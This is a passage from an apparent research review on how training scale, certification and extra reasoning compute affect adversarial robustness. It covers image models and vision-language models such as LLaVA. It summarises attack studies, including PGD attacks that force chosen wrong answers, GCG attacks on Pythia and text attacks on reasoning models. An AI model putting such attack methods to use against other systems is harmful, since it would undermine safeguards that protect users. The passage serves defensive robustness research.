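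Other studies relate robustness to scale in models that had only ordinary training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks shift colours, lay geometric patterns over the image, alter objects, add common kinds of corruption or replace photographs with artistic versions. They don't use the model's gradients or limit the change to each pixel.

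Averaged over these attacks, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 for each tenfold increase in parameters. These numbers come from separate fits, and larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59), so each fit partly measures the other variable. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

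$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Under this formula, model size accounts for about 27 points across the full range of models in the study, and the number of images accounts for only two (own arithmetic).

The formula does not justify spending almost all of an adversarial training budget on a larger network. Neither of its variables measures training compute, because a model may process each image many times. The models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. The small coefficient for data may therefore reflect differences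 in image quality as well as a weak effect of quantity.

None of the attacks in this fit searches for the worst perturbation within a radius, so even a perfect fit would not measure robustness to that worst case. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing next whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks. In the language-model study, increasing model size without adversarial training did not reliably protect against such attacks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

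### Compute spent at prediction time

A classifier's owner can also buy robustness after training, by using more compute for each prediction. The total is then

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{train}} + M\,r\,c$$

where M is the number of predictions, c is the compute for an ordinary prediction and r is the multiple the owner chooses to use.

The second term can grow quickly with randomized smoothing, another certification method. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them and takes the most common answer, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network gives its certificate in one forward pass. Prach and Lampert used 1,000 copies per image, and certified accuracy kept improving well as they added generated data. For a CIFAR-10 network with 93 million parameters, 1,000 copies take about 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs. At that rate, fewer than eight million predictions would use as much compute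 as the training run for the early-2023 record (own arithmetic).

Models that produce text can instead spend the extra compute on reasoning before they answer. In early 2025, Zaremba and colleagues reported that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less with altered images, where the attack success rate against the model o1-v fell from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning they showed.

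In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose as an explanation that a model has to identify what an attacked image shows before it can reason about the image or follow an instruction to ignore the attack, and that a model without adversarial training often can't. If so, extra inference compute should help more when training has already made the model somewhat robust, or when the attack is small enough that the image still resembles the training data.

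McDonald and colleagues tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA has an image encoder with brief adversarial fine-tuning at 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at up to 8/255, both when its image encoder learned from web images and when the full model learned to follow instructions. They increased inference compute crudely, by repeating the part of the prompt that contradicts the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed to force a chosen wrong answer, over 12 image-question combinations.

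| Model | Attack radius | No instruction | Instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within 100 steps. At 64/255, attacks took about 2.5 times as many steps with the repeated instruction for Delta2-LLaVA, but only 1.2 times as many for the original model (own arithmetic). The pattern fits the hypothesis well, but the number of steps only measures how long an attack takes, and an attacker who keeps going may still succeed. The averages are also imprecise, with standard errors of up to ten steps for Delta2-LLaVA.

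The evidence from ordinary reasoning is weaker. On 200 images that others had attacked in advance, letting the model write up to 500 tokens instead of five raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains are statistically significant at the 1% level. But the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 more correct images (own arithmetic), which are too close to show clearly that the robust models benefited more.

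InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a larger model trained in long reasoning, gave a clearer result. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image produced a significant gain on attacked images only after adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder. The fine-tuning was short. The highlighted checkpoint had processed about 108,000 images with two attack steps each, or about 1.2 million encoder passes at roughly 11 per image (own estimate). Fine-tuning takes this compute once, whereas the reasoning tokens take compute for every image the model classifies.

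Training and inference compute can also partly replace each other. The appendix to the same study compares several fine-tuning radii. At 4/255, training reduced the adversarial part of the loss more. With almost no reasoning, the model was more accurate on attacked images, but it gained less from reasoning longer. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the available gain. That model was also less accurate on clean images.

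For a model that will face altered images, these experiments support doing a modest amount of adversarial training before adding long reasoning, because the reasoning adds little without it. They don't give a formula for the best r, but the case for further training grows with M, the number of predictions the model will make, because the training is done only once. Longer reasoning suits a model that makes few predictions, or one that can reserve it for suspicious inputs. However, McDonald and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that more inference compute can make a model easier to attack when outsiders can see its reasoning or when it acts autonomously.
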